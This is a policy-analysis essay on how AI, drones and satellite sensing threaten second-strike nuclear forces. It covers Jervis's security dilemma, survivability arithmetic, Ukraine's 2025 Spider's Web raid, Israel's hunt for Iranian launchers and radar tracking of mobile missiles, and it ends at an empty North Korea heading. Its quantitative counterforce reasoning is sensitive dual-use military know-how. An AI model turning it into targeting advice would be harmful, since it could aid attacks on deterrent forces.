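# AI, Biotechnology and Counterforce: Dual-Use Threats to Nuclear Deterrence and National Defence

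## Counterforce, second strikes and the security dilemma

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening a nuclear response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat depends on weapons that can survive the attack. A state that can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage has a second-strike capability. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) defines mutual assured destruction as the condition in which two rivals each have this capability and each recognises that the other does.

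Owning many weapons does not guarantee this. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the American research institute RAND, made the argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* in 1958. Public debate at the time assumed that deterrence meant matching the enemy's bombers and rockets. Wohlstetter answered that one obsolete bomber carrying one outdated bomb might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles, so deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after such an attack.

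Counterforce means attacking an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons, instead of its cities. Its most ambitious form is a disarming strike, a first strike meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, describe three ways to limit the damage from an enemy's nuclear forces: attack the weapons before they launch, intercept them in flight, or disrupt the enemy's ability to give the launch order. The third means interfering with nuclear command and control, which is the people, sensors, computers and communications through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Satellites, interceptors and malicious software can therefore all be judged by their counterforce value, which is how far each reduces the retaliation its user should expect.

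Defenders can build more weapons than an enemy could destroy at once, conceal them, keep them moving, harden their shelters, or delegate launch authority so that officers can fire if they lose contact with the capital. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile, survives by moving and hiding. A ballistic missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by staying undetected. Ellison and colleagues regard all these protections as imperfect.

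### Why vulnerable weapons are dangerous

Suppose a government owns 100 missiles and expects an enemy strike to destroy 90 of them. It can use all 100 if it fires first, but only ten if it waits and the strike comes. The enemy can make the same calculation, and may press its demands harder because it thinks it could withstand retaliation from ten missiles. So the weaker government faces coercion in a dispute and, if the dispute worsens, a temptation to use its missiles before it loses them.

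Crisis stability means that no state has an incentive to strike first during a crisis. In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, Chyba (2020) extends the term to include robustness against mistakes, such as a false report of an attack or a breakdown in command. Arms-race stability means that no state has an incentive to build more weapons in response to a rival.

Fear of a first strike can make one more likely, even if neither side wants war. A small chance that one side will attack gives the other a reason to attack first, which gives the first side a further reason, and so on. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling, an economist who became a leading theorist of nuclear strategy, examined whether this compounding fear could drive two rational players to attack even if both understood it.

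The pressure to use nuclear weapons is probably greatest when a nuclear-armed state is losing a conventional war. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, point out that in peacetime almost any option is better than starting a nuclear war against a superpower. Once that superpower's aircraft are bombing command posts and leaders expect prison or death, restraint may look like the riskier choice. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, summarises the view of some observers that smaller nuclear states have reason to "go early and go massively".

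The remedies carry dangers too. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before it lands. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed on the ground but leaves leaders very little time to tell a real attack from a false alarm. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a roundtable on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) expect that states whose forces come under new threats may adopt launch on warning, lower their threshold for nuclear use, or give field commanders launch authority in advance. Horowitz and colleagues add that the states most afraid of losing their second-strike capability will be the most willing to accept risky automation.

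### Jervis's account of the security dilemma

A government that takes these precautions may have no aggressive aim, but its rival may still feel less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that it arises because no authority above states can enforce promises, and because many of the ways a state protects itself make others less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy also threatened every country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade.

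Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

The offence-defence balance involves two questions, one about money and one about timing. The money question, which governs arms races, is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Later strategists call this the cost-exchange ratio. If defence is cheaper, arms races die out. For example, if one side adds 100 units of force, the other might restore its security by adding 50, which provokes 25, and so on, until the two sides have added 200 units in total. If each response has to be larger than the move that provoked it, the build-up never ends. The timing question, which governs crises, is whether it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow, given the forces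 both sides already have.

Beliefs about the balance between attack and defence can matter more than the facts. In 1914 European governments thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they raced to mobilise. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

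Jervis argued that offensive and defensive forces can be told apart only sometimes. Fortifications cannot be used to invade, but tanks can either spearhead an invasion or cut one off, and anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, covered Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. Where the distinction holds, peaceful states can recognise one another and get warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

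| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises reward the side that strikes first | The dilemma persists, but states may find compatible ways to be secure |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; an aggressor's purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

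Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". No state can fend off a large nuclear attack, but each can make sure that the attacker suffers in turn, which Jervis treats as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. Missiles aimed at cities become defensive, because a government can credibly fire them only in reply to an attack on itself or its closest allies. Systems that protect cities, highly accurate warheads and anti-submarine forces become offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack. Jervis thought a world in which both superpowers relied on undetectable submarines would be doubly stable. If anti-submarine warfare became very effective, a world with the same submarines would favour offence, though he judged this unlikely.

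He also thought a state could neutralise a rival's spending on a first strike by spending much less on protecting its own forces. An American study of ways to limit the damage from a Soviet attack had already reached a similar result. Glenn Kent, then a brigadier general, spent most of a year comparing all the options, from missile defences to fallout shelters. Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* records that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, at less expense.

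All this holds only while governments believe that a second-strike capability is enough. If they think that a lead in warheads wins confrontations, or that they could fight a limited nuclear war in stages, they will want more, and the forces they buy to protect themselves will resemble those of an expansionist state. Jervis acknowledged this objection and replied that American statements had done much to create such beliefs and could help to dispel them. I find that reply only partly hopeful, because it doesn't help against a rival that has changed the balance through technology rather than rhetoric.

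AI and biotechnology make the scheme even harder to apply because they are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Chyba classes both as "enabling" technologies, which are not weapons in themselves but affect many areas of military and intelligence practice. Jervis's peaceful states infer one another's intentions from their military hardware. A rival can watch a missile-defence test, but without espionage it may not learn of a government's progress in AI until the technology is used in war, or even later. Chyba expects states that cannot see a rival's progress to assume the worst. He writes that formal arms control "seems fanciful" for biotechnology because costs are falling so fast and the commercial incentives are so strong.

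### Lieber and Press on accuracy and sensing

Jervis's optimism about nuclear weapons assumed that second-strike forces are cheap to protect. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press deny that this still holds. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that technology is eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals.

Accuracy is the better-documented half of the claim. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017, according to the Belfer Center summary *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who wants a 99 per cent chance of destroying one silo would need 49 warheads at the 1985 rate and two at the 2017 rate. For the same chance against each of 200 silos, the total falls from 9,800 warheads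 to 400.

Better sensing makes concealed forces easier to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press write that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved since then, as has the speed at which computers process the data and pass it to commanders. They also note that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine on patrol. Still, they call finding mobile forces "a major challenge" and accept that many countries could make their forces much safer given time and motivation. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* put more weight on the difficulty of finding mobile forces and judged that technology did not yet threaten the warheads the United States and Russia hide.

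Lieber and Press's policy conclusion is more contestable than the trend they describe. Conventional military power now depends on surveillance and precision weapons, and counterforce relies on the same capabilities. They infer that the United States will build them anyway, that arms racing is nearly inevitable, and that restraint would therefore gain little. In Jervis's terms, they describe a "doubly dangerous" world, in which offence has the advantage and offensive and defensive postures are hard to tell apart. But a state can buy surveillance for conventional war without using it to track a rival's submarines. How much this would reassure the rival depends on whether the rival can verify it.

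### Counting the survivors

A simple model shows how good a disarming strike has to be. Let a state have N launchers, and let an attack destroy each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average N(1-p) launchers survive. The chance that none survives is p^N, because the attack must succeed N times in a row. For 100 launchers:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
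|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

An attack that works nine times in ten sounds formidable and almost never disarms the victim. Even at 0.99, the attacker faces a 63 per cent chance that at least one launcher survives, and one missile may carry several warheads. This is why optimists, as the NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* reports, hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. (NIDS is Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies.)

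For a hidden launcher, p is the chance of knowing where it is at the right moment multiplied by the chance of destroying it there. If the attacker locates 60 per cent of 100 launchers, at least 40 survive on average, however accurate its warheads are. Extra warheads raise only the chance of destroying a launcher that has been located.

The number of launchers also matters, which complicates the case for disarmament. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, observed that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual answer on whether to limit missiles. At p = 0.9, a government that wants ten missiles to survive an attack needs 100, and a treaty that cut both sides to 20 would leave it with two.

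Launch on warning increases the retaliation an attacker should expect. At p = 0.99, the attacker expects one missile to survive. If the victim has even a one-in-ten chance of firing everything before the attack lands, the expected retaliation rises to about 11 missiles. A threatened government can achieve this just by changing its launch procedure, but it then runs a standing risk of launching on a false alarm.

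If a missile defence stops a share d of the missiles the victim launches, the average number that get through is N(1-p)(1-d). With d = 0.9, a defence facing an intact force of 100 single-warhead missiles lets ten through on average. If a first strike with p = 0.9 has already cut that force to an average of ten, the defence lets one through on average. If each interception is independent, adding the defence raises the chance that nothing arrives after the strike from 0.003 to 37 per cent. A defence that would do poorly against a full attack can therefore make a first strike much more effective. Chyba describes the worry in China's case that American defences might catch the few missiles that "leak through" an American first strike.

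### Faults that launchers share

The analysis so far assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that disables many systems at once. If such a failure disables the whole force with probability q, and the attack otherwise proceeds as before, the chance of no retaliation becomes q + (1-q)p^N. With q = 0.05, p = 0.9 and N = 100, this chance is about 5 per cent, nearly 1,900 times the figure without the common-cause failure, even though the average number of survivors falls only from 10 to 9.5.

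Adding launchers therefore protects a state against separate attacks on each launcher, but not against an attack on shared software or crews. If each separate attack succeeds with probability p = 0.9, going from 100 launchers to 200 makes it extremely unlikely that all of them will be disabled. With a shared fault, the chance of no retaliation cannot fall below q, however many launchers the state has. Dividing the force into two, with separate software, crews and communications, reduces this risk. If each half had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, both would fail in only one case in 400.

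A 5 per cent chance of escaping retaliation should not tempt a sane attacker, but it may frighten the defender, who cannot easily measure q and has reason to plan for the worst. The attacker also has trouble measuring q, because testing a hidden fault may reveal it to the defender and prompt a repair. Attackers have shared faults too, because one wrong assumption about where launchers hide could make them miss dozens at once.

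A shared failure can paralyse a second strike without destroying anything. Trinkunas and Lin describe non-nuclear means that could do this, including computer attacks that cut nuclear forces off from their commanders. Halting a mobile launcher for a few hours can matter as much as hitting it, because the launcher survives by moving away from where the enemy last saw it. If an attack would destroy a moving launcher half the time and a stationary one 95 per cent of the time, stopping 100 launchers cuts the average number of survivors from 50 to five. The halt helps the attacker only if other weapons arrive before it ends. Otherwise the force recovers and can still retaliate, so an attacker relying on immobilisation has to know how long it will last.

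## The June 2025 drone attacks on Russian bombers and Iranian missile launchers

In June 2025 two air attacks, twelve days apart, struck the kinds of weapons that a second strike can depend on. Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers built to carry nuclear missiles. Israel hunted Iran's mobile missile launchers, which had only conventional warheads but were hidden and moved much as nuclear launchers are. Neither attacker used nuclear weapons, and both relied partly on small drones that they had smuggled into the target country beforehand.

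### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched drones from trucks inside Russia at the bases of Russia's long-range bombers. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) reports that the attack took a year and a half to prepare. In *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, the missile researcher Hoffmann writes that 117 drones targeted five bases.

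Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, explains that Russia spread out its bombers to protect them after Ukrainian drones repeatedly hit their base at Engels. Only about a quarter of Russia's hundred or so military airfields have a long enough runway, and only four could house the bombers permanently. Some went to Belaya in Siberia and Olenya in the far north, the two bases where the drones later did all their confirmed damage. Russia had not built shelters for the bombers, which Starchak blames mainly on an old assumption among Russian planners that fear of a nuclear reply would stop anyone from attacking part of the nuclear force.

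According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, the drones hit 41 aircraft, most of them beyond repair, and caused more than $7 billion in damage. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported that a senior NATO official accepted that about 40 aircraft had been damaged but counted only 10 to 13 as destroyed. Satellite images support the lower number. Liang counts seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and one cargo aircraft. Radio Free Europe journalists counted 13 aircraft, according to Militarnyi's *Operation Spider’s Web*. Hoffmann cites analysts at the defence-intelligence company Janes, who confirmed that at least 22 aircraft were destroyed or heavily damaged.

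Much of the gap arises because a drone can "hit" an aircraft without destroying it, or fail to explode, and satellite pictures may not show shrapnel holes. Newdick (2025), in *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault*, examined each base and found other reasons. Two radar planes in the Ukrainian footage were probably already out of service, and at least one lacked some of its engines. Clouds delayed clear pictures while Russian crews removed wreckage. About a dozen is therefore a firm minimum for aircraft destroyed, and 41 is at best the number that drones reached.

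Estimates of the share lost vary even more, because few of Russia's bombers are fit to fly at any one time. Starchak quotes about 20 per cent of operationally ready long-range aircraft. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites estimates that Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of operational strategic bombers.

The seven Tu-95MS bombers were about 1 per cent of Russia's force for nuclear retaliation, which Hoffmann puts at about 700 land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and strategic bombers. Even that share overstates the raid's counterforce value, because Hoffmann doubts that Russia expects its bombers to survive a full-scale nuclear war. The loss matters more to Russia's conventional bombing of Ukraine. Starchak notes that Russia builds about one strategic bomber a year, so replacing seven would take at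 least seven years.

### Operation Rising Lion

At about three in the morning on 13 June, Israel began a 12-day air campaign against Iran's missile force, nuclear programme and military leaders. About 200 fighter jets attacked more than 100 targets in the initial strikes, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). Covert teams inside Iran also used drones to disable missile launchers. Iran's first response, about six hours later, used only drones, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that the covert attacks were the likely reason.

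Iran had planned to fire about 1,000 ballistic missiles but fired only about 200 on the first night, starting some 16 hours after the Israeli attack began. Weaknesses that the launchers shared explain much of the shortfall. *The 12 Day War, Part II* (2025), an analysis that draws on satellite images, reports that Iran planned to gather the missile force's staff in one bunker outside Tehran if attacked by surprise. Israel bombed the bunker after they arrived. Iran also kept its launchers in tunnels too deep for Israeli bombs to reach, so Israel bombed the entrances. According to two Iranian officers cited by the Institute for the Study of War, this made it impossible to move missiles quickly from storage to their launch points.

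Iran's air defences collapsed within days, which surprised many observers after two decades of investment (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2025). Israel had destroyed radars for some of Iran's best anti-aircraft missiles the previous October. Once the defences had collapsed, armed drones could circle above the launch areas and attack launchers as they came out. Every launch also revealed a launcher's position (Cicurel, 2025, *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates*). Israeli aircraft also struck the machinery that Iranian engineers were using to restore launch sites. Israel lost several drones but no crewed aircraft.

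Over the first three nights Iran attacked in waves of 20 to 33 missiles, by Cicurel's count, but in the last two days it sent one or two at a time. The nightly total fell from about 200 on the first night to 65 on the third and about 30 on the fourth. The destruction of launchers can't explain all of this 85 per cent drop, since Israel claimed to have destroyed only about a third of them at the time. The Israeli military attributed the drop to Iran's difficulty in coordinating large attacks, the Institute for the Study of War reported, while Cicurel thinks Iran also chose smaller waves to expose fewer launchers at once. Both explanations are probably true.

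The smaller waves did more damage per missile. Iran fired 574 ballistic missiles over the whole war, and about 10 per cent hit populated areas, but the share rose to 37 per cent on 22 June. Cicurel attributes the rise to more advanced missiles and cluster munitions. *The 12 Day War, Part II* adds that Israel may have been running short of interceptors and that Iran had learned which places were poorly defended. An attacker who relies on missile defence to intercept the missiles that survive a first strike can't assume that it will stop the same share every day.

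### Counting the launchers

The Israeli military (IDF) announced that it had destroyed more than 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total. Militarnyi's *Israel Destroys at Least 44 Iranian Ballistic Missile Launchers* reports that an independent analyst counted at least 44 destroyed launchers in the IDF's strike videos. Both figures could be correct because the IDF may not have published video of every strike, but public evidence supports only the lower figure.

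There are reasons to be careful with the figure of 120 launchers. Binnie (2025), in *Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions*, found that an Israeli spokesman first attributed it to a single night, but another official said the next day that it covered the whole campaign. One video showed the destruction of an old launcher whose missiles cannot reach Israel. Satellite images showed some bases intact and others with blocked tunnel entrances that Iran might be able to clear.

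The question of blocked tunnels came up again in 2026, when the United States and Israel fought a second, longer air war against Iran from 28 February until a ceasefire in April.

| Date | Who made the estimate | State of Iran's launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2025 | Israel | More than 120 destroyed, about a third |
| 24 June 2025 | Israel | About 250 of 350 destroyed |
| Mid-March 2026 | Israel and Western governments | 60 to 66 per cent destroyed |
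| Early April 2026 | Israel | About 25 per cent operational, leaving out buried ones |
| Early April 2026 | US intelligence | About half intact, perhaps counting buried ones |
| Early May 2026 | US intelligence | About 70 per cent still in the field |

Iran had adapted between the wars. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes launchers spread across the country and hidden in barns, thickets and under bridges. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that by mid-March the estimated launcher losses had barely risen in a week of intensive bombing. The two April estimates, from Ynet's *US intelligence* and from Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues at CNN, differ mainly over whether a launcher behind a collapsed entrance counts as lost.

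Later evidence supported those who had counted the equipment sealed underground as intact. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes American assessments that Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities within weeks. American commanders had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia. They had therefore sealed many entrances, which only delayed Iran's access, instead of destroying what lay behind them.

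### Civilian technology and the part AI played

Ukraine used first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and transported them on ordinary cargo trucks. Its operatives controlled them over Russia's mobile phone network, according to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*. An analyst quoted there compared a $500 drone with a bomber worth tens of millions of dollars. At that price, all 117 drones would have cost less than $60,000. The comparison understates the cost of the attack because it leaves out 18 months of work by an intelligence service. The attack will also be harder to repeat now that Russia has seen it.

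The SBU claimed only a modest role for AI, though many people thought it had claimed more. In its statement, it described a mix of human control and autonomous software, in which some drones that lost their signal switched to AI and continued along a pre-planned route. Newdick could not confirm this. If it is accurate, the software handled navigation. The SBU did not claim in the statement that AI found the bombers or decided to attack them. The bombers were easy to find because they stood in the open at well-known bases.

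In Iran, the drones over the launch areas were military aircraft, and the search for launchers also depended on human agents and control of the air. The Associated Press reported in June 2025 that Israeli officers had used AI to sift intelligence while preparing the attack. This may have saved a lot of labour, but no public evidence shows how many launchers it helped to find. Finding hidden launchers in satellite images is a separate problem, and neither operation provides much evidence on whether software can do it.

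### The radar strikes and Russia's nuclear doctrine

Ukraine had already attacked a more sensitive part of Russia's nuclear system, the early-warning radars that detect incoming missiles and give leaders time to launch on warning. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and days later Ukraine attacked another near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. The Washington Post reported that American officials had told Kyiv they were worried. A Ukrainian official replied that the radars helped Russia to track Ukrainian weapons. Russia could still have read the strikes as damage to its deterrent against Washington, because the United States, unlike Ukraine, had nuclear missiles that could exploit a gap in the warning network.

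Russia revised its nuclear doctrine that November. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) includes, among the conditions for possible nuclear use, an attack on important state or military infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The 2020 version had a similar clause. CISAC's *ATACMS, Storm Shadow and Nuclear Risk* identifies a new condition, a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. The revision also lowered the threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. A "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity is now enough, whereas the attack previously had to threaten "the very existence of the state", as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* notes.

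Spider's Web fits these conditions poorly. The drones took off inside Russia, so they crossed no border, and losing 1 per cent of the force would hardly disrupt a nuclear response. The radar strikes come closer to meeting the clause on infrastructure. But the conditions only permit a nuclear response, and the president decides whether to order one. The doctrine also lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles, so Russia does not want its response to be predictable.

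Russia answered Spider's Web with conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukraine. This restraint dismayed Russian military bloggers, according to The EurAsian Times' *Nuclear Attack On Ukraine*.

Starchak attributes Russia's restraint to the bombers' conventional use. Russia had used them for years to fire conventional cruise missiles, first at Syria and then at Ukraine, and some were carrying such missiles when the drones arrived. The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig told Meduza (2025) that Russia's ability to retaliate rests on land-based and submarine missiles, and that the bombers serve mainly to demonstrate power and readiness to act. On this account, Ukraine struck a conventional force that also had a nuclear role, and Russia had no reason to think its second-strike capability was in danger.

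*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* gives a more pessimistic interpretation of the attacks. Russia had long warned that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could lead to a nuclear response, but Ukraine attacked them anyway. Perhaps the threat was never credible against a country fighting for its survival.

One raid cannot settle which explanation is right, and each has different implications for how Russia would respond to an attack on another target. If Russia held back because the bombers mattered little, an attack on something that matters more could end differently. Hoffmann thinks Russia would see the destruction of a ballistic missile submarine in dock, for example, as crossing a significant threshold. Trinkunas and Lin warn that an attacker may expect its enemy to hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even when the attack badly damages the enemy's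 nuclear forces. An attacker who drew that conclusion from Spider's Web would be generalising from a case in which restraint was relatively easy.

### How far the results apply to other arsenals

Parked bombers are the most vulnerable part of a nuclear force. Unlike submarines at sea, they have thin skins and depend on long runways at known locations.

Iran's launchers are a better test of counterforce than Russia's bombers, because they were mobile and their crews were trying to hide them. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, quotes Hoffmann as saying that the 2025 campaign was arguably the first to destroy such launchers from the air on a large scale. The campaign undercuts the common use of the 1991 Gulf War as proof that this can't be done. CSIS cites a 2014 argument by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that the stakes and intelligence in 1991 were quite unlike those of a real campaign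 against nuclear forces. Israel had spent years preparing and believed its survival was at risk, so its campaign was closer to the nuclear case.

Israel's campaign greatly reduced the retaliation it suffered, so it had counterforce value, but it fell far short of a disarming strike. By Israel's own figures, it destroyed 71 per cent of the launchers in 12 days. About 100 survived, and Iran fired 574 missiles during the campaign, of which 57 hit populated areas. If even a few of those had carried nuclear warheads, the result would have been catastrophic for Israel. Israel could attack because it was prepared to accept the damage that conventional warheads would do.

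Iran's storage practices also made the work easier. *The 12 Day War, Part II* notes that Iran stored missile bodies, warheads and liquid fuel separately, so crews needed time to assemble a missile before they could leave the tunnel. Nuclear states that keep their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime share this weakness, unlike those with loaded missiles on patrol. Few attackers could keep drones over a major power's territory for 12 days. CSIS reads the two operations as a warning for China's arsenal, but concedes that the United States could not count on control of the air in a war with China.

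Governments may react to the danger anyway. Starchak expects that Russia could make up for lost bombers by strengthening its missiles and submarines, while no one is verifying the numbers. American planners would see a growing Russian missile force and might not accept that Russia was compensating for a Ukrainian raid.

### Protecting the bases

Russia's defence minister promised shelters for the strategic bombers in July 2024. A few days before the June attack, his officials showed him a model of a half-open fabric hangar that would not have stopped a drone. Some crews had laid tyres across the wings, which the US military says is meant to confuse weapons that recognise a target by its image. Starchak saw no guarantee that Russia would build anything stronger even after the raid. Shelters slow take-off and tie the aircraft to the few bases that have them. Newdick points out that moving the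 bombers further away makes them less useful against Ukraine.

The day after the raid, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, publicly asked what the United States would do if someone attacked it in the same way. CSIS describes a severe lack of defences around American strategic bombers. In August 2025 the Pentagon created a joint task force, JIATF 401, to speed up defences against small drones. Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, announced in October 2025 that troops would get wider powers to shoot down drones near military bases. These measures cover all bases, and there is no public information on how much protection they have added at nuclear ones.

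CSIS argues that the United States should go further, with sturdier facilities for its bombers and short-range interceptors around its missile silos. Neither would protect a city, so a rival that plans only to retaliate against cities would still be able to do so. In Jervis's terms, these defences can be distinguished from offensive measures, which is rare in this field. One drawback of shelters is that they hide bombers from the satellites that rivals use to count them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed hangars only if they did not hinder monitoring, but it expired in February 2026.

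## Radar satellites and image recognition against mobile missiles

An attacker could not count on flying drones over Russia or China, as Israel did over Iran, so it would depend heavily on satellites to search for their mobile missiles. Such a search would threaten a large part of the world's nuclear forces. Bracken explains in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that nearly every nuclear-armed state except the United States has come to prefer mobile missiles since the 1990s, because precise weapons can destroy missiles at fixed sites.

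To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect an object, identify it as a launcher, track it through traffic, and hit it before it moves away. The launcher survives if any step fails. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 34 per cent of launchers survive.

### How far a launcher can go between looks

Suppose a satellite spots a launcher on the road and the next satellite arrives 20 minutes later. At 50 km/h the launcher could have driven about 17 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 900 square km. This area grows with the square of the time between satellite passes.

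| Gap in coverage | Furthest distance at 50 km/h | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 km | 55 square km |
| 20 minutes | 17 km | 900 square km |
| 90 minutes | 75 km | 17,700 square km |

These are upper limits, because launchers need roads or firm ground. A launcher confined to one straight road would be somewhere on a 33 km stretch after 20 minutes. Each junction adds road to search, and the attacker still has to pick out the launcher from everything else on those roads.

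Once the launcher is found, a weapon still needs time to reach it. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, an assessment of five technologies, put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. Cruise missiles would take hours to reach nuclear forces inside Russia or China. American crews can give a missile a new target within minutes, but only before launch. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive updates in flight, for fear that an enemy could block the signal or divert the warhead.

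The alternative is a barrage that covers everywhere the launcher could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several to a dozen nuclear warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can use many roads or drive off them. Attacking 100 launchers would take 1,200 warheads at a dozen each, or 3,600 at three dozen each, while New START allowed the United States 1,550 deployed warheads. But a launcher whose crew has no warning may stay parked, and then one or two warheads on its last known position could be enough.

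### How radar finds vehicles from orbit

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that occur over land about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. Cameras could have seen all four bases at once for only 64 hours of that year.

Radar works at night and through cloud. A radar satellite sends out pulses of radio waves and records the echoes. From hundreds of kilometres up, an antenna small enough to launch would normally produce a very blurred picture. In synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), software combines echoes recorded at many points along the satellite's orbit, as if one enormous antenna had collected them. The resulting image can show details smaller than a metre. SAR works best when the scene is still, because a vehicle that moves during the exposure may appear smeared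 or in the wrong place.

Ground moving target indication (GMTI) detects the movement itself. Because of the Doppler effect, an echo from something moving towards or away from the radar returns at a slightly different frequency. This is hard to measure from orbit because the satellite moves at about 7,500 metres a second, while a launcher at 50 km/h moves at only 14 metres a second, so software has to find a tiny difference inside a very large shift. Canada's RADARSAT-2 has still detected passenger vehicles driving as slowly as 8 km/h. GMTI loses a vehicle when it stops and has trouble with one driving across the radar's line of sight.

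A tracking system therefore needs SAR for parked launchers and GMTI for moving ones, and it has to match detections from the two. GMTI reveals little about a vehicle's shape. If a launcher leaves a depot with ten trucks and the convoy splits up, the attacker may need a sharp SAR image of each vehicle to work out which one to follow.

Radar operators also have to choose between scanning a large area coarsely and holding the beam on one spot for a sharp picture. Examining one suspicious vehicle leaves less time to search the next valley. The beam reaches the ground at a slant, so ridges can hide the roads behind them. A vehicle also produces a different pattern of echoes from each angle, which makes it harder to recognise on the next pass.

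### The satellites that exist and what full coverage would cost

In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a military radar constellation for tracking mobile missiles. Fetter and Sankaran report that its most capable design had 21 satellites and would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to develop and build, plus about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20 to 40 per cent of the time and, on the most optimistic assumptions, monitored it for fast-moving vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time. Raising the imaging coverage to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra satellite costing about $1 billion. Congress cancelled an early programme for such a system because of the cost.

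Commercial satellites have since become far cheaper. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 radar satellites. Each weighed 85 kg, cost $5 million to $10 million and could show details as small as 25 centimetres. At least four other companies, including Umbra and Capella Space, had announced constellations of their own.

Even at these prices, full coverage would be expensive, because each small satellite can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs could. Matching all 21 satellites in the 2007 plan would take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost between $10 billion and $21 billion before launch and operation. That is less than the 2007 plan, but a better reason than price to buy small satellites is that a large number of them would shorten the time between observations and be harder for an enemy to shoot down.

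Governments are also launching far more satellites. The United States has military radar satellites, and its Space Development Agency has begun to build large constellations of small satellites for other military tasks. Fetter and Sankaran wrote in 2024 that China had launched more than 400 satellites in about two years as part of an effort to improve military surveillance and targeting. Only some of these satellites carry radar, and the governments keep the performance of the best ones secret.

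### The dispute over North Korea

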